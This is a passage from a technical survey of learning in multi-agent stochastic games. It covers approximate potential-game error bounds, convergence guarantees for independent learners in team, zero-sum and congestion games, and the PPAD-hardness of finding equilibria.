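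| change in V_i − change in B | ≤ (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × range(F_i) = γ / (1 − γ) × range(F_i)

Two earlier examples meet this bound exactly. In the two-state game, player 1's dummy term is 0 or −1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 9, which is the gap when player 1 leaves the dual optimum. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the dummy term is 3 or −2, so the bound is 45, which is the gap when a player switches to defection against tit-for-tat. In both games, the other player's reaction shifts the dummy term by its full range at every step after the first.

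An optimal policy of the dual MDP is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε is γ / (1 − γ) times the largest range of any player's dummy term. This is the approximate version of Theorem 1 of Mguni and colleagues. The inheritance claim holds approximately when the dummy terms vary little or the players heavily discount the future. The factor γ / (1 − γ) is about 0.11 at γ = 0.1, 1 at γ = 0.5 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

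When players are patient, the error should be judged against the size of the values, because both grow with γ. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and dummy terms vary by 0.01, then at γ = 0.99 the error is at most 0.99, while values can reach 100. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, rewards range from 0 to 5 and the dummy term varies by 5. At γ = 0.9, a constant function's error is at most 50, so the error of 45 is hardly better.

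The bound on what players can gain at the dual optimum is also nearly tight. When player 1's dummy term in the two-state game is −5a_2, player 1 can gain 40.5 by deviating, and the bound is 45.

B need not be the function with the smallest mismatch. In the two-state game, suppose player 2 switches between matching the state and always choosing the opposite action, while player 1 switches between its two constant actions. From state 1, the gains around this path sum to 18, so α is at least 4.5. One function that achieves 4.5 is

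B − ½ (d − 5.5)(b_1 − b_0)

where d is the expected discounted number of steps in state 1 and b_s is the probability that player 2 plays 1 in state s. When play starts in state 0, 4.5 replaces 5.5. The α of this game is therefore half the mismatch of B.

The derivation of the error bound does not use state transitivity, so the bound holds in every stochastic potential game (SPG), provided that the range of F_i is taken over states as well as actions. State transitivity only keeps differences between states out of that range.

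The error is smaller if players have little influence over the state. Suppose that changing one player's action alters the probability of any set of next states by at most δ. Two states can differ in G_i by at most range(F_i) / (1 − γ), so a changed action shifts the expected G_i at the next step by at most δ times that. Since this can happen at every step, the total error is at most

δγ / (1 − γ)² × range(F_i)

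This improves on the first bound when δ is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, it lowers the factor from 9 to 0.9. When δ is 0, the game meets the condition of Leonardos and colleagues that actions do not affect transitions.

### Bounds for perturbed team games and congestion games

In a perturbed team game, player i's reward is r(s, a) + ξ_i(s, a), where r is common to all players and ξ_i is a small private interest of size at most m. Guo and colleagues use the discounted sum of r as the shared function and prove that α ≤ 2m / (1 − γ)².

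A shorter argument gives a better bound. Under any joint policy, V_i differs from the discounted sum of r by at most m / (1 − γ), so when the policy changes, the changes in these two quantities differ by at most 2m / (1 − γ). At m = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20, compared with 2,000 from the published formula. The published proof includes the first half of this argument but then applies a recursion that adds another factor of 1 / (1 − γ). This may partly explain why the computed α in the paper's three-player example grows much more slowly with γ than the formula does.

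In a Markov congestion game, players choose resources in each state, and the congestion they cause affects the next state. Each state has an exact potential of the kind Rosenthal found, but players influence future states, so the values generally have no exact potential. In the version that Guo and colleagues study, each of N players earns c_e(s, w_e) / N from a resource e that it uses, where w_e is the fraction of players using it. If the transition probabilities change by at most ζ per unit of change in these fractions, then

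α ≤ 2ζγ S E Ψ_max / (N(1 − γ))

where S is the number of states, E the number of resources and Ψ_max the largest discounted sum of the potential.

The bound shrinks as N grows, but so do the players' rewards. If each player uses one resource and c_e lies between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1 / (N(1 − γ)), so a constant function has at most that mismatch. The bound improves on the constant function only if 2ζγ S E Ψ_max is below 1, regardless of N. With four resources that are each either normal or congested, γ = 0.9 and Ψ_max near its ceiling of 10, ζ would have to be below about 0.0009. A player's influence on the state and its reward both fall as 1/N, but its dummy term, which comes mostly from the other players, does not.

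Guo and colleagues also show how to compute an upper bound on α for any finite game. They consider only functions that are discounted sums of some φ(s, a) and look for the φ with the smallest mismatch y. For fixed policies, the discounted time spent on each state and joint action does not depend on φ, so every constraint is linear in φ and y. The problem is a semi-infinite linear programme, with finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for every starting state, player, pair of that player's policies and joint policy of the others. The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of players.

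For very large populations, Liu and colleagues find approximate equilibria when their reward condition holds but their transition condition does not. At these equilibria, the long-run returns of any two actions in use in the same state differ by at most ε, which they bound both before and after solving the problem. This is weaker than an ε-Nash equilibrium because it does not compare the actions in use with unused ones, so it holds automatically in any state where everyone takes the same action.

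### Nash regret

Convergence results for approximate potentials usually concern Nash regret, which is the average, over T updates, of the most any player could gain by deviating from the current joint policy. If the Nash regret is at most ε, at least one of the T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues apply the independent learning rule of Ding and colleagues, in which each player updates its policy in every state in proportion to its long-run returns. They assume that players know these returns exactly. One of their two bounds is, up to a constant,

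√( min(D, S)⁴ N A / (1 − γ)⁶ ) × √( C/T + N²α )

where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient, A the largest number of actions and C the range of Φ. The term C/T vanishes with more updates, but N²α remains, because Φ can misjudge the effect of the players' changes in every round.

This remainder is often too large for the bound to be informative. With rewards between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 1 / (1 − γ). For two players with two actions each, D = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is below 1 / (1 − γ) only if α is less than about 0.0000004. Etesami makes the same criticism.

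A second algorithm from Guo and colleagues changes one player's policy in one state at a time, choosing the change with the largest immediate improvement. Its bound does not multiply α by N², but someone has to compare every possible improvement, so the players are no longer independent learners.

In practice, learning can work in games far outside the range the theory covers. Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on a game in which 16 players vote on a project. Everyone earns 1 if at least half approve, and each player also has private rewards and costs. They describe the perturbation as 0.1, but one player earns a private reward of 1, as much as the common reward, for voting in line with the current level of excitement. The learners still settled on policies that keep excitement high. The convergence plots measure the distance to each run's final policy, so they show that learning settled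 but not that it reached an equilibrium.

Etesami proves bounds that hold with high probability for a single run, rather than on average over many runs. The players use a natural gradient rule that keeps every action's probability at or above a fixed minimum. In the episodic version, they keep their policies fixed until they have visited every state often enough, and the part of the regret that learning removes shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of episodes. In the fully online version, each player uses one sample per time step and updates its policy only in the state just visited. That part of the regret shrinks as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as much play.

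In general, the online bound depends on α^(2/15), which is 0.54 when α is 0.01, before the constants. If the shared function is a discounted sum of some φ, as B is, the bound adds only α itself. To get this better bound, however, each player has to estimate how its actions affect the discounted sum of φ rather than its own value.

These bounds avoid the coefficient D, but they include another term that more learning cannot remove:

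L(1 + L) / (1 − γ), where L = γδ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is again the most that one player's action can change the next state's probabilities. Ignoring constants, this term is below the ceiling of 1 / (1 − γ) only if L is below about 0.62. At γ = 0.9, this requires δ to be below about 0.07, even if α is 0. In the two-state game, where player 1 chooses the next state, δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

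### Congestion games with independent resources

Etesami applies these results to congestion games in which each resource has its own state, which changes according to that resource's own load. There are n players, each uses at most q resources at a time, and costs lie between 0 and 1. Let δ_e be the most that one additional user can change the probabilities of a resource's next state. The discounted sum of Rosenthal's potential then has a mismatch of at most

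4nqγδ_e / (1 − γ)²

Unlike the bound of Guo and colleagues, this one does not grow with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of resources.

The players in this algorithm learn only from their immediate costs and ignore how their actions affect the future, in effect treating each state as a separate one-shot congestion game. This works if δ_e is small, because the players then have little influence on the future, and when one player changes its action in a given state, its immediate cost changes by the same amount as the potential. The regret shrinks as T^(−2/15), down to a floor that tends to 0 with δ_e.

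The floor depends on the product nδ_e, so having many players does not make it small. If a resource responds to the fraction of players using it, δ_e falls as 1/n, so nδ_e stays the same. For ten players who each use one resource, and γ = 0.9, the mismatch bound is 3,600δ_e, which is below the ceiling of 10 only if δ_e is less than about 0.003.

Etesami illustrates the theorem with users who send jobs to shared machines and observe only their own delays. Whether the condition on δ_e holds depends on what the state records. If the state is the exact length of a machine's queue, one extra job will often change it, so δ_e will not be small. A single job may have much less effect on a coarser state, such as whether a machine is running normally or slowly.

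### Decentralised learning with a near-potential function

A small α does not ensure that Φ and the players' values have similar gradients. Φ could have small ripples that slope the wrong way, and learners who take small steps follow slopes. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore require the error to shrink with the size of the policy change:

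| change in V_i − change in Φ | ≤ κ ‖π_i′ − π_i‖

where ‖π_i′ − π_i‖ is the distance between the two tables of action probabilities. They call Φ a Markov near-potential function. Since two such tables are at most √(2S) apart, α is at most κ√(2S). Every finite game has a near-potential function, but κ may be large. In an SPG, B is one, because a small change of policy shifts the next state's probabilities only slightly and so changes G_i only slightly.

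The learners use the continuous actor-critic rule from the group's earlier work on MPGs, in which each player updates its estimates of long-run returns faster than its policy. The proof shows that Φ keeps rising as long as some player could gain more than Z(κ + λ) by deviating, where λ allows for random exploration and Z grows with the number of players, √S, the mismatch coefficient and 1 / (1 − γ). The policies therefore reach the set of approximate equilibria in which no player can gain more than this. They may leave the set again, so the theorem, like the one in the earlier work, guarantees only that Φ does not fall below its lowest value in that set in the long run.

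A second theorem gives a stronger result if the game has finitely many equilibria, Φ changes at a limited rate and κ + λ is small enough. The policies then end up near a single equilibrium, and their distance from it tends to 0 as κ and λ do. Neither theorem gives a rate.

The first theorem gives no information about the two-state game. Since α is 4.5 and √(2S) is 2, κ is at least 2.25 for any choice of Φ. With γ = 0.9, Z is at least 40, so the proof guarantees a rise in Φ only when some player could gain more than 90, but no player's value can change by more than 20.

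## How the guarantee compares with team, zero-sum and general games

Nearly all earlier guarantees for learners in stochastic games depended on how the players' payoffs relate to one another. Mguni and colleagues hoped that a potential function would remove this restriction. Whether it does depends on what the earlier proofs assumed about payoffs and what potential games instead require of the transitions and the players' information.

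### Nash Q-learning and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

Many learning methods treat each state as a one-shot "stage game". Player i's payoff in the stage game at state s is Q_i(s, a), its reward for the joint action a plus the discounted value of later play. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning* (2023) traces this view back to Shapley. During learning, players only have estimates of the later values, so the stage games change as those estimates are updated.

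Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, let each learner observe everyone's actions and rewards and estimate Q_i for every player. After a move to state s′, the learner computes a Nash equilibrium of the estimated stage game there and updates

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γ Nash_i(s′) ]

where α is a step size and Nash_i(s′) is player i's payoff at that equilibrium. The proof of convergence requires the stage games that arise during learning to have either a global optimum, which gives every player its highest possible payoff, or a saddle point, which is an equilibrium where no player loses if the others deviate. All global optima of a game give the same payoffs, and so do all its saddle points, so it doesn't matter which one the learners compute.

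*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) turned the two conditions into two kinds of opponent, friend and foe. A learner facing a friend values a state at the maximum of Q_i over all joint actions, while one facing a foe uses the minimax value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. The learner no longer needs to know the others' rewards, but it must still see their actions and know whether they are friends or foes.

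Every team game has a global optimum and every two-player zero-sum game has a saddle point. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found it hard to think of other natural cases. The prisoner's dilemma is one. Mutual defection is a saddle point because a player who defects always receives at least the 1 it gets there. But the battle of the sexes game has neither, although its rewards have a potential. Suppose the players care only about the immediate reward. If each treats the other as a friend, A chooses action 0 and B chooses action 1, each hoping for its favourite outcome, and they receive −1 and −2. If each treats the other as a foe, both randomise evenly and receive 0 on average, but A could then average 2 by always choosing action 0.

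Even a game that meets one of the conditions at the end of learning can violate both along the way, and nobody can rule this out in advance. Suppose two players move to state x if both choose action 0 and to state y if both choose action 1, and the game otherwise ends with no reward. State x is worth 10 to each player, while y is worth 6 to player 1 and 8 to player 2. Once the players know these values, both choosing 0 is a global optimum. But if their estimates for y are already correct and those for x have reached only 70% of the true values, x seems worth 7 to each. Player 1 then prefers x and player 2 prefers y, so the stage game is another battle of the sexes.

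Learning can converge even when the stage games violate the conditions. Hu and Wellman tested their method on two grid games whose stage games did so. Learning always converged in the game with a single equilibrium Q-function and sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, learners using their method were more likely to find a jointly optimal path than learners using ordinary single-agent Q-learning.

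The definition of a Markov potential game (MPG) has the advantage of depending only on the game, so learners' intermediate estimates cannot violate it. Learners in an MPG also don't need to see one another's actions or compute equilibria.

### Independent learners in team games

Every team game is an MPG, whatever its transitions, so the convergence results for independent policy gradient apply. Ding and colleagues prove a faster rate for team games than for MPGs in general. With two players, two states, two actions per player, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their bounds, ignoring constants, are about 8 million updates for a team game and 64 billion for an MPG whose potential has a range of 10. The proof for team games also allows a step size about 32,000 times as large.

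Arslan and Yüksel had already proved convergence for independent learners with a different method in *Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015). Play proceeds in long phases. During each phase, every player keeps its policy fixed, apart from occasional random actions, and runs ordinary Q-learning on its own rewards to learn its best responses. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy is not a best response switches with some probability to one that is.

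Inertia, the chance that a learner does not switch, keeps learners from overshooting forever, which a potential alone does not prevent. If two drivers are both on the north road and each switches with probability 1/2, the probability that exactly one switches is also 1/2, so they need two phases on average to end up on separate roads.

Under mild conditions, Arslan and Yüksel's learners reach an equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. In such a game, players who switch to best responses one at a time can get from any deterministic joint policy to an equilibrium. Every finite MPG is weakly acyclic because each of these switches raises the potential. Some games that are not MPGs are also weakly acyclic, such as the two-state counterexample to Theorem 1 of Mguni and colleagues. In that game, Arslan and Yüksel's learners therefore reach the equilibrium that the dual MDP misses.

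### Reaching the best joint policy

A team can settle on a poor equilibrium, like the two players who end up with 1 each instead of 10. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, use a repeated game to show that this loss has no limit. Each player loses *a* if both choose action 1, gains *a* if both choose action 2, and loses *a* + 1 if their choices differ. Choosing action 1 together is an equilibrium, but its value is 2*a* / (1 − γ) below the best, and *a* can be any positive number.

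The difference matters especially when one designer supplies all the learning rules. Shoham and colleagues argue that equilibrium analysis has no role in that case, since the players are not free to deviate. The designer wants a good joint policy.

Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore change what players do at the end of each phase. Each player compares the sum of its estimated long-run returns over all states with its best recent totals. If the total is about as good, the player almost always keeps its policy or switches to a best response. If it is clearly worse, the player is much more likely to try a random policy. The players therefore leave poor joint policies quickly and good ones rarely. In the long run, they use a team-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − ε, for any chosen ε above 0. The result also covers common interest games, where rewards may differ but all players strictly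 prefer the same set of joint policies.

The price is speed, and the proof gives no rate. It does show how rarely satisfied players may experiment. In an idealised version of the method, the share of time spent away from the optimum is at most

g / (g + Π_i (k_i / M_i))

where g is the sum of the players' probabilities of random experiments when satisfied, k_i is player i's probability of one when dissatisfied, and M_i is its number of deterministic policies. Suppose that there are two players with two actions each, k_i is 0.5, and the players should spend at most 5% of the time away from the optimum. With two states, a satisfied player may experiment in about one phase in 2,400. With ten states, the figure is about one in 160 million. By contrast, a central controller that knows the game can find the team optimum by solving the dual MDP.

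With a little communication, players whose rewards differ can also aim for good equilibria. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), players observe the state and their own rewards, and exchange single-bit messages to coordinate on equilibria that maximise a welfare measure chosen by the designer.

### Zero-sum games and cycling

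In a two-player zero-sum game, R_2 = −R_1. Shapley proved that the highest value player 1 can guarantee itself equals the lowest value to which player 2 can hold it. Every equilibrium gives player 1 this value, called the minimax value, and any equilibrium policy of player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of player 2. Unlike players in a team, the two players therefore don't have to coordinate on one equilibrium.

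In the game where A and B want opposite states, the rewards always add up to 2, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Methods for zero-sum games can therefore solve it, although it is not an MPG. For γ = 0.9, A's minimax value is 11 from state 0 and 9 from state 1.

The proofs for MPGs do not carry over to zero-sum games, because no common function rises when both players improve. In matching pennies, let x and y be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. A simultaneous gradient step of size η changes x to x + 2ηy and y to y − 2ηx, which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 4η². The players therefore circle the equilibrium and move away from it, however small the step. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows fivefold in about 82 updates. In a one-shot game, their average policies still approach the equilibrium. Averaging relies on payoffs being linear in each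 player's policy, but values in a stochastic game are not.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by giving one player much smaller steps than the other. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its worst-case value, which cannot improve beyond the minimax value. For a target error of ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, the slow player's steps are about 1/32,000 the size of the fast player's, ignoring constants.

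After a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, the slow player's worst-case value is within ε of the minimax value on average over the run. The theorem does not cover the fast player's policy. To obtain a good policy for each player, they could run the method a second time with the roles reversed. Each player sees only the state and its own actions and rewards, but the two must agree in advance which one is slow. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich leave open whether players can do without this agreement.

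*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin et al., 2021) removes the need for different roles. Each player estimates the return from each of its own actions and the value of each state. It updates the value estimates much more slowly, so the stage games hardly change while the players adapt to each other. The players' policies then converge to an equilibrium with probability 1, but the result gives no convergence rate. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that players using methods of this kind need not know that the game is zero-sum.

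When players keep separate value estimates, the stage games need not be zero-sum during learning. If player 1 values a state at 5 and player 2 values it at −3, their payoffs from moving there add up to 2γ instead of 0, where γ is the discount factor. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) identifies this as the main obstacle to a proof of convergence, and it becomes worse when the players learn at different rates. In *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023) prove that players can use different kinds of learning rule and still converge, provided that γ is small enough.

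### Methods that work for both teams and opponents

An independent learner may not know whether it is in a team or facing an opponent, so a method that works in both cases is useful. Ordinary gradient play succeeds in teams but can diverge in zero-sum games. Ding and colleagues prove that a variant, optimistic gradient play, converges in both for two players. In its simplest form, each player steps along 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is its current gradient and g_{t−1} the previous one. This amounts to predicting that the gradient will change by the same amount again. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, x² + y² then shrinks by about 4% per update in the long run, whereas it grows by 4% under ordinary gradient play.

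In stochastic games, the players combine this rule with slowly changing estimates of the values. The same parameters work in both kinds of game, and the policies approach equilibrium, not just their average. The proved bound on the average gain from deviating shrinks only as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many updates. For a team with two states and two actions per player, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 6 × 10^28 updates, ignoring constants.

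Two other methods have similar aims. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) studies a form of fictitious play for games in which only one player affects the transitions. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026), each player uses only its own payoffs and keeps a fast estimate of its immediate prospects and a slow estimate of long-run values. Its guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games and team games with any number of players. With these methods, players don't need to know which of the two kinds of game they are in, but it must be one of them. Ding and colleagues prove their result for games with identical rewards, not for all MPGs.

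### Why general games are hard

PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, every node of a very large directed graph has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. No such algorithm is known.

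Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-hard, and a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state, so stochastic games are at least as hard. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium of a stochastic game is in PPAD, so by this measure adding states does not make the problem harder.

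In one-shot games, coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations. Linear programming finds such equilibria efficiently, and many independent learners reach them on average. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that they are hard to find in stochastic games if the recommendations may depend only on the current state. Finding even a rough approximation that holds in every state is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns. Because only one player acts in each state of such a game, there is nothing to correlate, so the equilibrium is essentially a Nash equilibrium.

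The result limits how quickly independent learners can converge in general stochastic games. If they reached an approximate equilibrium in memoryless policies after polynomially many updates in every game, with each update taking polynomial time, then simulating them would find such an equilibrium efficiently. No learning rule can converge this quickly in every game unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Learners may still converge slowly, or quickly in special classes of games.

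Players can also learn policies that depend on the time step. For an error of ε, one can ignore everything after about log(1/ε) / (1 − γ) steps, which is 46 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The last step is a one-shot game. Once it is solved, the step before it is also a one-shot game with known later values, and so on back to the start. Memoryless policies can't be found in this order, because the same policy determines both the present and the later values. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give a decentralised algorithm that learns time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria, using an amount of play polynomial in the size of the game and linear in the number of players. The players need a shared source of randomness. Other methods, including V-learning, produce policies that depend on the history of play, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains.

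Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when one player determines all transitions and each player has two actions. It becomes easy if that player also has no effect on rewards, because the other players can then solve each state separately and the controlling player faces an ordinary MDP. The two-state counterexample to Theorem 1 has this form, so it is among the easiest stochastic games to solve.

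Because of the reporter construction, finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in state-transitive stochastic potential games (SPGs). The polynomial-time claims of Mguni and colleagues therefore cannot hold for all of these games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

### What potential games relax and what they require

MPGs relax the payoff assumption of team games considerably. Players can disagree about which joint policy is best, and, as in the prisoner's dilemma, all of them can do badly at the equilibrium they reach. But MPGs do not generalise zero-sum games. If a one-shot zero-sum game has a potential, then u_1 = φ + F_1(a_2) and −u_1 = φ + F_2(a_1). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

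u_1(a) = ½ [ F_1(a_2) − F_2(a_1) ]

Each player's best action is therefore the same whatever the other does. The same algebra applies to the values in a zero-sum MPG, so the only zero-sum games that are also potential games are those with no real strategic interaction.

Team games and zero-sum games keep their defining property under any transitions, because identical rewards give identical values and opposite rewards give opposite values. Potential games can lose theirs. Unless the rewards are identical up to constants or weights, an SPG is an MPG only if the transitions, or the information on which players base their policies, prevent each player from influencing its own future dummy terms. Moving from team games to potential games therefore replaces a restriction on payoffs with a restriction on how players can affect and observe the state. The new restriction is reasonable for drivers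 on roads whose condition depends on the weather, or for transmitters that see only their own batteries. Most games where players respond to a shared state that they also change do not meet it, so only approximate guarantees remain.

The table compares the main guarantees. Unless it states otherwise, players observe the state and their own actions and rewards.

| Payoff assumption | Transitions | Further information or agreement | What players reach | Known rate |
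|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage game in learning has a global optimum or a saddle point (Hu and Wellman) | any | everyone's actions and rewards | equilibrium values | none |
| Identical rewards (Ding and colleagues) | any | shared step size | ε-Nash equilibrium | about 1/ε² updates with exact returns, 1/ε⁵ samples |
| Common interest (Yongacoglu and colleagues) | every state reachable from every other | shared phases | team optimum, with probability at least 1 − ε | none |
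| Opposite rewards, two players (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich) | any, if play eventually stops | who learns slowly | near-minimax policy for the slow player | polynomial in 1/ε |
| Identical or opposite rewards, two players (Ding and colleagues) | any | exact returns, shared step sizes | Nash equilibrium | error shrinks as T^(−1/6) |
| Potential for values (MPG) (Ding and colleagues) | must preserve the potential | shared step size | ε-Nash equilibrium | about 1/ε² updates with exact returns, 1/ε⁵ samples |
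| Potential in each state and state transitivity | any | none | no general guarantee | finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard |
| None (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang) | any | shared randomness | time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium | polynomial |
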